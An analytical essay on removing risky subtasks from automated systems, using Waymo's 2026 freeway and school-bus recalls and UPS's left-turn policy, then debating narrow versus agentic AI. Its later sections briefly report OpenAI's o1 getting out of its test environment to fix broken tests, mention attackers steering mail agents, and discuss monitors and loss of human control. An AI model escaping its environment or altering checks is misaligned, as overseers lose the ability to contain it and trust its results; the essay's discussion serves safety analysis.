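For years Waymo sold rides on city streets only. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, starting in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (2026). It later added Miami and Austin.

On 11 April 2026 in Phoenix, a Waymo car drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews such events, began meeting on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. The recall filing with NHTSA mentions this restriction but doesn't give its length or the cities it covered. News reports usually date Waymo's freeway removals from May, after this restriction began.

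On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the freeway lane next to them and entered lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). This time the committee restricted freeway driving the next day. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive themselves on freeways. Waymo owns the fleet and the remedy was new software, so nobody had to bring a car in.

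Waymo began installing that software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. It started to resume freeway operations on 25 June, presumably with cars that already had the update. Passenger trips on freeways seem to have resumed later. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) also dates it to late July. The 25 June date in the filing may refer to cars without paying customers.

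The 13 entries in the filing happened on only three days. Waymo's cars share software and maps, so if one car misreads a closure, the cars behind it will probably misread it too, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. This is a good reason to remove the subtask from the whole fleet at once. While freeways are open, Waymo could also take the smaller step of routing every other car away from a stretch as soon as one car enters a closed lane there. This would not have stopped the first car on 18 May, but it might have stopped some of the other six.

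### Two faults behind one mistake

The filing lists poor recognition of construction zones and too much priority for other freeway hazards as possible faults behind the May entries. The two faults would look the same to a bystander, but they need different repairs.

A simplified example shows how they differ. Suppose a car is in a lane of merging traffic, next to a lane that cones have closed. The software moves into the closed lane whenever

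P × W < R

The car enters a lane when P × W is less than R, where P is the software's estimate of the chance that the lane is closed, W is the penalty for entering a closed lane, and R is the penalty for staying put, perhaps beside a truck that is drifting over. Let W be 10 and R be 3. If P is 25%, the car enters, because 2.5 is less than 3. Engineers can correct this by doubling W to 20, after which the car enters only if P is below 15%. But if P is 2%, the car still enters, because 0.4 is less than 3. That car needs better recognition, because no reasonable penalty can make up for such a low estimate.

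Waymo's real software is more complicated, but the example shows why the company had to fix both faults. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs, so a heavier penalty alone would have done little. In the Bay Area, where several lanes were merging, how the cars ranked hazards could have mattered as much as what they recognised.

The June update addressed both faults and made the car slow down in suspected construction zones. Each change can also make the car too cautious. A high penalty for closed lanes may keep it out of an open lane that has a few stray cones beside it, and it may be hit from behind if it slows down on a freeway for a construction zone that isn't there.

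In the first version of the filing, dated 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols", according to NHTSA. Waymo described the changes in more detail on 2 July, a week after it had begun to return to freeways. It gave no figures for how often the new software still missed a closure or reacted to one that didn't exist, so outsiders could not judge whether the cars were ready.

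### Closed lanes again

Waymo filed another recall (26E086) on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

| Dates in 2026 | Known entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
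| 18 May | 7 in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving the next day and updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Suspended freeway rides on 11 November, the day California banned them |

In May Waymo had taken its cars off freeways within a day, but in the autumn it kept them on freeways through eight incidents and tried an update first, perhaps partly because those incidents were spread over five weeks instead of falling on a single day. According to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the update was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones. Suspending freeway driving on 6 November would have prevented those three entries.

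The effect of the June repair is harder to judge. The table shows 11 entries in the 40 days after the repair, compared with 13 in the six months before it. The higher rate may reflect a deterioration, more freeway driving by October, or a closer search for closed-lane incidents. The spring filing also mentions "other events" without counting them. To measure the repair's effect, outsiders would need to know how many closures the cars encountered in each period, which Waymo has not published.

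California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its decision on two incidents. In one, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. These entries may be among the eight incidents in the recall filing, or they may involve the three cars that the filing dates to 9 November, in which case one of the dates is wrong.

The other incident happened on 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Highway patrol officers were using two cars to hold back traffic while debris was cleared from the road, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, describes a Waymo racing up the passing lane to get past them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A DMV spokesman listed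 this incident as one of the two that led to the ban, ABC News reported, although the department's formal reason mentions only construction zones. Dnistran, however, calls the incident unrelated to the ban.

The traffic break shows an advantage of removing a whole subtask. The June software improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the change doesn't cover officers holding back traffic on an open freeway. A car that stays off freeways can't drive into a closed freeway lane or try to overtake a traffic break there, even if Waymo didn't foresee either situation.

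The ban took effect on 11 November. The DMV found that driverless freeway operation posed an "imminent hazard" because the incursions had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final remedy, so the suspension also served as the recall's interim remedy, much as restrictions had for the flood recall.

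Waymo filed another recall the same day for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already fixed the fault in software, according to Rivers. Waymo could hardly have removed this subtask, because an officer may start directing traffic at any junction and a route planner cannot predict where.

### Who decides when the cars are ready

In June, Waymo's own committees decided when to resume. The recall filing had to describe the remedy, but the company did not have to prove beforehand that it worked. In California, the ban now requires Waymo to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will then decide whether freeway driving can resume. It has set no timetable.

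The DMV's order doesn't apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where the suspension is voluntary, so Waymo could return to freeways there first. This would give California useful evidence, but the road crews in those cities would bear the risk while Waymo collected it.

California's condition seems better than the June arrangement because the company loses money every day its cars stay off freeways, which gives it a reason to be optimistic about its own repair. But the DMV has not published a pass mark. Without one, it could approve the cars' return based on a convincing description of the software, which is roughly what the public had in July.

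### Testing with a specialist behind the wheel

Removing a subtask makes it harder to show that the system has improved, because a car that never drives on a freeway never encounters a freeway closure. Waymo addresses this by continuing to test on freeways with "trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel". California's ban applies to driverless cars, so it still allows tests in which a person can take over.

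In such a test, the software drives towards real cones beside real trucks, and the specialist brakes or steers if the car heads for the closed lane. Waymo has therefore stopped carrying paying passengers on freeways, but its software still drives there on a smaller scale, under a specialist's supervision.

These tests have weaknesses. When a specialist takes over, engineers can't see what the car would have done next, so they have to estimate it, usually by replaying the scene in a simulation. The specialist also has the dull job Bainbridge described of watching a system that seldom fails. And a test fleet may not encounter enough closures.

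If test cars pass n closures without entering any, and the closures are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of entering one is about 3/n. Waymo would therefore need about 3,000 closures without an entry to show that this chance is below 1 in 1,000.

Whether that would be good enough depends on the size of the service. If Waymo's customers took 25,000 freeway trips a week and one trip in 50 met a closure, the cars would meet 500 closures a week. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then put a car into a closed lane about every two weeks. To limit this to one car a year, Waymo would need a failure rate of 1 in 26,000. To demonstrate that rate, its cars would have to pass about 78,000 closures without entering a closed lane.

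The closures also have to differ from one another. If 50 test cars each drive past the same 60 closures, Waymo gets 3,000 passes but far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, for the same reason that seven cars could make the same mistake on 18 May. Waymo will probably have to rely on simulated closures for much of its evidence, and the DMV will have to judge how realistic they are.

Testing with specialists is still much better than not testing, although it is far more useful for showing that a car isn't ready than for showing that it is. It can reveal common faults quickly. If the software tried to enter one in every 100 closures, Waymo would have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once in the first 300.

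### The removal that Waymo refused

American drivers must stop for a school bus when it shows flashing red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped correctly and then drove on too soon.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The feature caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

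The car had detected the bus and stopped for it, but, as in the freeway case, one goal wrongly outranked another. The case also shows that a subtask can go wrong after years of good performance, even if nobody changes the rules for it. A company that tests its cars thoroughly before restoring a subtask therefore has to test them again whenever it changes software that the subtask depends on.

The first known incident happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Schools recorded more violations, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour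 des infractions*.

The restriction that Austin's school district requested would have been easy to enforce, because a car can detect school bus hours with just a clock. Detecting a stop arm takes good perception, and deciding when to move takes good judgement. If buses run for two hours each morning and two each afternoon on 180 days a year, the cars would have been off the road for 720 hours, or about 8% of the year. Those hours overlap with commuting hours, so the share of rides lost would probably have been larger. Waymo could also have offered to avoid only the streets with bus stops, if the district had shared its routes.

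Waymo had an argument for refusing to stop its service during school bus hours. Some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, so stopping would have made children safer only if Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses more often than those drivers did. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers do this. The argument is sound, but the filing doesn't include the rates, so nobody outside the company can check the result.

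The company also pointed out that the car's sensors remained fully functional while it drove past a bus, so it could still brake for a child. But a child who steps out from in front of the bus may be hidden until the last moment, which is the situation the law is meant to prevent. Waymo acknowledged in its filing that driving past a stopped school bus may carry a higher risk of collision than waiting.

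### Before and after the software fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query, which is not a finding of fault, was meant to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to find the causes of the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete.

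The public doesn't know how many incidents happened before or after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is hidden, so we know only that a "majority" came after the fix. That is less informative than it seems because the two periods differ so much in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months. If NHTSA counted incidents right up to the query, the period after the fix includes about eight months of school.

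NHTSA's statement shows that the fix did not end the problem, but it is compatible both with a useless fix and with one that prevented most incidents. Suppose there had been five incidents a month for two months before the fix. If the fix had done nothing, another 40 would have followed in eight months of school. If it had prevented 70% of incidents, 12 would have followed, which is still a majority of the 22 in total. These counts would understate the fix's effect if the fleet grew or if school staff looked more carefully for violations once they knew about them.

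Waymo replied that it has had no citation for a school bus violation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but it implies at least one citation several months after the fix. Citations also undercount violations. The first known incident, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, led to no citation. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March. A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which the car passed it, which Waymo could probably calculate from its driving records.

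Some of the later incidents may have been unrelated to the original fault. At least one Waymo illegally passed a school bus because remote assistance staff gave it wrong information. Correcting the car's priorities would not prevent that, because the car was acting on a person's mistake. Better training for remote staff might prevent it, as might a rule that the car must remain stopped whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm. If the incident happened during the agreed hours, the restriction Austin wanted would have prevented it, whether the software or a person made the mistake.

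### What each choice cost and prevented

For passengers, the freeway removal mostly means longer journeys. Waymo says its cars still provide more than half a million trips a week on city streets. The removal that began in May lasted about five weeks according to the date in the filing, or about ten weeks if customers had to wait until late July. The November removal was still in force at the end of the month. Waymo refused Austin's request and kept its full service there, which left the remaining risk with the children who ride the buses.

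Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days to 9 November. At that rate, without the removal, they would have done so roughly six or seven more times by 5 December. This estimate is probably too high, because companies tend to remove a subtask just after an unusually bad period, and the following weeks would often have been better anyway.

Nobody knows how many injuries were prevented by removing freeway rides. None of the 11 entries hurt anyone, but even if one entry in five caused an injury, there would be a 9% chance of seeing none in 11. The risk of the trips that replaced the freeway rides is also unknown, as with Cruise's left turns.

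It is unknown what would have happened around school buses if Waymo had agreed to the restricted hours. The service would have recorded no violations during those hours, but some of its passengers would have ridden with human drivers, who might also have driven past a bus.

A control group would help answer both questions. Waymo could restore freeway driving in some randomly chosen cities and keep its cars off freeways in the others for a few months. Cars that stay off freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes, so counting these entries in the cities with restored service would soon show how many are prevented by removing freeway driving.

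Injuries would take far longer to compare. If Waymo's half a million weekly trips average five miles each, its cars drive 2.5 million miles a week. At the fleet's past rate of about 0.66 injury crashes per million miles, they would have one or two injury crashes a week. Researchers would need more than 600 such crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between the two groups at the usual significance level. Collecting them would take about seven years, even if every trip could use a freeway.

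Waymo has to reopen freeways somewhere first, so it could choose the order at random and publish the results at almost no extra cost. That would provide a control group without keeping freeways open despite a known fault, which would be unreasonable. The school bus dispute offered a similar chance for comparison. If Waymo had stopped operating during bus hours in Austin but not in Atlanta, the two school districts could have compared how many vehicles of any kind drove past their buses, including the human-driven cars that replaced Waymo's.

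## Whether limiting scope only postpones risk

After Waymo's cars returned to freeways in 2026, they drove into closed lanes again. A critic of removal could treat this as the normal pattern and argue as follows:

1. Developers restore removed subtasks because customers want them.
2. The system is no safer by then, because its faults appear only in use.
3. The service has grown in the meantime, so the same faults do more harm.

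On this view, removing a subtask changes when people get hurt but not how many.

### How well the premises hold

Companies have restored most of the subtasks they removed from AI products so far. Waymo restored freeway driving, Cruise restored unprotected left turns, and Anthropic let its mail connector send email. A company loses revenue while part of its service is missing, and a competitor may offer that part. But a subtask can return in a safer form, and some removals last. The delivery company UPS has steered its drivers away from left turns since the 1970s.

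The premise about faults also has some support, since Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in the autumn despite its June update. However, developers usually remove a subtask because they have already found a fault. They can work on that fault without involving customers, even if other faults stay hidden.

The premise that the service grows is the easiest to check. Waymo's November freeway recall covered about 16% more vehicles than the one in June. But the developer decides how widely to restore a subtask. It could start with a few cars in one city and expand only if that goes well.

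The argument also has a logical problem. If faults appear only in use, a developer can find and fix them only by keeping the subtask. Removal would then increase total harm instead of just delaying it.

### A worked example

Suppose a subtask causes 10 serious events per million trips. Customers take 1 million trips in year one and 3 million in year two. The developer can keep the subtask in both years or remove it for year one.

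| Choice | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it, and use halves the rate by year two | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Keep it, and nobody learns anything | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Remove it for a year, and testing halves the rate | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Remove it for a year, and nobody learns anything | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If the developer learns as much from testing as it would from public use, removing the subtask permanently prevents 10 events. If public use would have halved the rate of events and the developer learns nothing during the removal, removal causes five extra events. If nobody would have learned anything either way, removal still prevents 10.

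Testing doesn't have to be as good as public use. Let u be the share by which a year of public use would cut the rate, and t the share by which a year of testing would cut it. With N₁ trips in year one and N₂ in year two, removal lowers the total when

u − t < N₁ ÷ N₂

The postponement argument depends heavily on growth. Here N₁ ÷ N₂ is one third and u is 50%, so testing has to cut the rate by more than about 17%. If the service grew to 10 million trips in year two, the required cut would be more than 40%. If the service didn't grow at all, removal would reduce the total number of events from 15 to 10 even if testing didn't lower the rate.

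A failure to learn also causes extra events after year two. Suppose each year of public use halves the rate again, and year three also has 3 million trips. A system that customers had used throughout would cause 7.5 events that year, while one that returned in year two with nothing learned would cause 15. The removal would then have led to 12.5 extra events by the end of year three, up from five at the end of year two.

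The developer could instead restart with 1 million trips in year two, even if it has learned nothing. That would cause 10 events, and the service would then follow the same path as before, one year later. The delay would only postpone the risk. Fewer events would still have occurred by any given date, but customers would also have had fewer trips.

These totals leave out what customers do during the removal. If their replacement trips cause four events per million, removal with good testing gives 19 events, still fewer than 25. If the replacements cause more than 10 per million, removal does harm even when testing works as well as public use.

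In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves found that introducing self-driving cars when they are slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Their estimate is a good argument against holding back a car that already drives better than people. It applies less to a subtask that the car does worse than the rest of its driving, where the developer may not know whether people would do better.

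Delay is therefore useful when developers can learn without exposing the public to the risk. Ordinary trips are a slow way to learn about rare faults. At 10 events per million trips, 100,000 test trips would produce about one event if the test cars drove where customers go. If testers sought out difficult situations and met them 50 times as often, the same number of trips would produce about 50 events, and the test driver would have a chance to stop each one. Customers would have to take 5 million trips to produce as many.

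### Learning by use, by testing and by waiting

Economists have had a similar argument about how fast society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that this result depends on society learning about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

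In Gans's model, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods without knowing whether it is harmful. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period but causes damage of 3 if the AI is harmful, and the planner counts second-period results at 90%. If the chance of harm is 45%, the planner expects to lose 0.35 in the first period (1 − 0.45 × 3). But full adoption reveals whether the AI is harmful, so the planner can keep it only if it is safe. The expected gain in the second period is therefore about 0.50 (0.9 × 0.55 × 1). The total expected gain is about 0.15, so trying the AI is worthwhile despite the expected first-period loss.

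If a laboratory could answer the question equally well, the planner could wait and gain the full 0.50. If nobody could learn anything, the planner should adopt only when the chance of harm is below 33%. When people can learn from use, this limit rises to about 49%. The 2024 manuscript's formula for the limit has a sign error, but the 49% figure follows from its description of the payoffs.

Whether the planner can reverse adoption also matters:

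| How the planner learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | An optimist should slow down, while a pessimist may have reason to start |
| In the laboratory | No change | An optimist should slow down, while a pessimist should do as before |

Waymo can take its cars off freeways within a day, so the decision to allow freeway driving is reversible. Under Gans's model, it would then be better to restore it early, but only if Waymo couldn't learn the same things from tests and the expected harm in the meantime was small enough. But an injury to a road worker can't be reversed, and the worker didn't choose to take the risk.

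Gans thinks laboratory learning works best when the thing being studied behaves the same way in the real world, as a drug or a building material usually does, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. By this reasoning, Waymo can learn a lot about traffic cones on supervised drives, but the developer of a mail agent can learn less from tests, because attackers will look for whatever they missed.

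Companies may learn less than expected even from real use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes between what a company learns from full deployment and from a pilot. Lessons from deployment may be of little use if they apply only to a fragile system that the company will soon replace. A pilot can be worth more if it produces tests that also work on the next system. Similarly, Waymo may discover many quirks of its software during a year of freeway trips, but that knowledge may be of little use if the company is about to rewrite the software.

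*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers learning from both use and the passage of time, since some side effects take years to appear. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology. The cap changes as evidence comes in. In the paper's model, this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much it cares about harm to others. Waiting can also give people time to develop protections.

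Removing a subtask is like capping it at zero. Judging by Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company could raise the cap in steps rather than ban freeway driving or restore it everywhere. But they assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, a reason for caution that applies less to a robotaxi company.

### UPS and left turns

UPS shows that a hard subtask can stay removed for decades. In the 1970s, the company began planning deliveries in right-hand loops so that drivers seldom had to turn across oncoming traffic. Its routing software, ORION, now does much of this planning.

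UPS has greatly reduced its left turns but hasn't eliminated them. CNN's *Why UPS Trucks (Almost) Never Turn Left* (2017) reports that the company doesn't ban them. Its software can add a penalty to a left turn, such as 20 seconds, and choose another route if that one is then faster. Kendall's *Why UPS Drivers Don't Turn Left And You Probably Shouldn't Either* (2017) reports that about 10% of turns are still left turns.

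The most quoted benefit is a saving of 10 million gallons of fuel, but sources disagree about what saved it and how long that took:

- Carter (2014), in *UPS Offers Keys to Fuel Efficiency*, reported that UPS credited its left-turn policy with almost 10 million gallons over ten years.
- UPS (2016), in *ORION: The algorithm proving that left isn't right*, credited the same amount per year to the whole routing system, on 55,000 routes.
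- Kendall gives the yearly figure as a result of routing that avoids left turns.

If Carter's figure is right, avoiding left turns saves about 1 million gallons a year, a tenth of the 10 million usually claimed. ORION also shortens routes in ways unrelated to left turns. Kendall's figure of 20,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year doesn't fit the 10 million gallons either. Burning a gallon of diesel produces about 10 kg of carbon dioxide, so 10 million gallons would produce about 100,000 tonnes, which is the amount UPS claims ORION saves.

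All these figures come from the company. The television programme MythBusters did its own test and found that avoiding left turns saved fuel even though the route was longer, but it used only one truck.

The evidence on safety is less direct, because none of these accounts compares UPS's crash rate before and after the policy. CNN cites a federal study of crashes at junctions in which a left turn was the critical event in 22.2% of cases and a right turn in 1.2%. These figures are shares of crashes rather than risks per turn, but most drivers probably make similar numbers of left and right turns, so a left turn is likely many times more dangerous. If drivers made equal numbers of each, three right turns would carry about a sixth of the crash risk of one left turn (3 × 1.2 ÷ 22.2), before counting the extra distance.

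However, right turns also endanger pedestrians and cyclists. Automotive Dive's *Right turns on red puts pedestrians at risk, Mineta study says* cites a 1984 study that found 60% more collisions with pedestrians and about twice as many with cyclists at junctions that allow right turns on red. UPS's policy probably prevents crashes, but nobody has published figures showing how many.

The policy seems to have lasted mainly because it saves UPS money. Customers care about when their parcels arrive, so they don't lose anything they would notice. A driver with more than a hundred stops can also visit them in an order that avoids most left turns, whereas a commuter with one destination has fewer options. Drivers can still turn left when the alternative would be absurd, so there is little pressure to abandon the policy.

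City-wide restrictions seem to depend on similar conditions. San Francisco, Salt Lake City and Birmingham, Alabama, are restricting left turns, according to The Conversation. Civil engineer Gayah (2021) argues that such bans work best at busy central junctions, where other routes add little distance and few drivers turn left anyway.

Oncoming traffic makes left turns dangerous for any driver, so no software update would give UPS a reason to bring them back. Cruise removed left turns because of a particular fault, and once it had updated the software, it had no reason to keep sending passengers on detours. Freeway driving is more like Cruise's case, because it saves passengers time and Waymo expects to fix the problem.

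### The case for narrow AI

Researchers have a similar disagreement about whether developers should limit the scope of AI systems in general. Some want systems that answer questions or perform narrow services rather than agents that pursue goals across many kinds of work. Others expect any such limit to be temporary.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI far more capable than people could be a large collection of services, including services that develop new services, rather than a single agent. A translation system, for example, could know a great deal about the world and still only translate. If services can do everything people want done, Drexler argues, general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value". This challenges the premise that demand will lead developers to restore the capabilities they leave out.

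Drexler did not consider services safe in themselves. He warned in the report that they could help bad actors, lead to addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also called for more research into how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a more specific alternative called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Neither part would have goals in the world.

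A system that only makes predictions can still affect events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't gain accuracy by making its own forecasts come true.

Scientist AI has three proposed uses: speeding up scientific research, helping people build more advanced AI safely, and checking the actions of agents. To check an agent, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This would guard against harmful actions without removing the agent's ability to act. Including this use is also a concession that developers may build agents anyway. Scientist AI was a research plan when it was proposed, so the case for its safety rested on argument rather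 than a record of use.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would allow agents but limit how much they control. They describe five levels, which might look like this for a mail assistant:

| Level | What the model controls | Mail example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing that the program does next | It summarises a message |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It marks a message as urgent or not |
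| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | It chooses the recipient and text of a reply |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, and whether to continue | It works through the inbox, replying as it goes |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | It writes its own program to send mail |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises as people give up more control, and they found no clear benefit from the top level of autonomy, where an agent writes and runs its own code. Their best argument concerns security. At the first four levels, the developer decides which functions exist and can block communication with outsiders. An agent at the top level can create functions that nobody thought to block, so the developer can no longer list everything to remove.

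Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence from earlier research and product descriptions. They don't compare how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm. A mail agent can also leak a mailbox without being fully autonomous. Full autonomy is hard to define, too. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as running code "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code writes and runs programs, but a sandbox can limit what those programs reach, so whether such an agent qualifies depends on how well its sandbox works.

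### The pressure towards agents

The best-known argument against relying on narrow AI is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay uses "tool AI" to mean a system that only gives people information, and argues that agents will outcompete such tools in two ways.

One reason limits on scope may not last is economic. If a person has to approve every action and approval takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the work. As the AI improves, the person causes a larger share of the delay, and the company has more reason to remove the person. Gwern adds that people want to reach their destination more than they want good directions from a map program.

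Acting also makes a system better at learning. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became better than any human only after playing against itself and seeing the results of its own moves.

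Gwern also warns that a tool can be unsafe because of what its training data leaves out. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system trained only on their work has no examples of what follows one, and so it may fail badly when something unusual happens. This resembles the premise that faults appear only in use.

The economic argument has held up well. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases on their own. That July, OpenAI launched an agent that could fill in an order. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

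The argument about learning is less of a problem for removal. AlphaGo learned by acting, but on a simulated board, where a bad move hurt nobody. A developer can likewise let a model act in simulations during training and still sell it without the tools to act in the world. However, acting in training can teach the model bad habits as well as skills, and it will still have both if someone later connects it to tools.

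A related objection is that the abilities developers limit for safety are often the ones that make a product valuable. Companies pay for agents that act quickly and without supervision, which also makes the agents' mistakes hard to stop. This is true of many subtasks, but not all. A mail agent that can write only to people the user already knows may still do most of what the user wants, and a stranger can no longer get it to send the inbox to a new address.

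A developer can also accept the loss of value temporarily, starting with tasks that people can check quickly and allowing the agent to do more as its record improves. This works for common faults, but a good record is weak evidence that rare ones are absent. If the limits stop 95% of failures and the other 5% include the worst, the developer may widen the agent's scope shortly before one of the worst failures occurs.

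*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further than Gwern, arguing that developers can't simply choose to make tools because training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If this is right, withholding tools from a model is not enough, and the developer also has to stop it from finding substitutes. The example is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model, but it doesn't show that every such limit will fail.

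### What the delay is for

A developer that limits what its own system does can reduce the risk from that system, but may do little about the risk from AI as a whole. If Waymo stays off freeways, its cars can't hit a freeway road crew, whatever its competitors do. When one laboratory decides not to build agents, however, another can still build them, perhaps with the first laboratory's tools.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that even if developers had safe tools, such as Drexler's services, others could easily use the same methods to make dangerous agents. The essay quotes Drexler's later statement that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". Drexler's services are therefore better understood as a way to get useful work from AI, and perhaps to prepare for agents, than as a way to stop anyone from building them.

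*LLMs as a planning overhang* takes the postponement argument to its extreme, suggesting that it might be safer to speed up research on agents and slow down research on planning tools. Its reasoning is that if developers hold back agents while language models get better at planning, the first powerful agents will have much better planners available to them. This argument uses the same premise about growth, applied to capability instead of the number of trips. It depends on agents being inevitable and on nobody making enough progress on safety in the meantime. If researchers do make that progress, later agents may be more capable but less dangerous.

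*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this trade-off. The model has one risk for each month that people use an AI system and another for each step to a more capable system. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. Without safety research, this adds risk from the extra months of use and leaves the risk from the steps unchanged. As in the robotaxi subtask example, a delay in which nobody learns anything can increase the total risk.

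The scenario covers the time between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, development takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan then considers limiting the risk in any one month, and allows a delay of at most 12 months so that a rival can't overtake.

To stay under the limit, safety research has to halve the danger of the final system almost six times. This would take about 17 months even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety. One plan that meets both conditions is to do only safety research at first and then follow the original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to develop AI at the original pace, and can use the rest for more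 safety research.

In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years. These figures illustrate the trade-off but aren't forecasts, because Gan takes the starting values from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The plan fails if a month of safety research provides much less protection than the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how much it provides. Waymo can count how many closures its test cars pass without entering a closed lane. There is no comparable count for the loss of human control, so a government that ordered a year's delay would have trouble telling whether it had made AI any safer.
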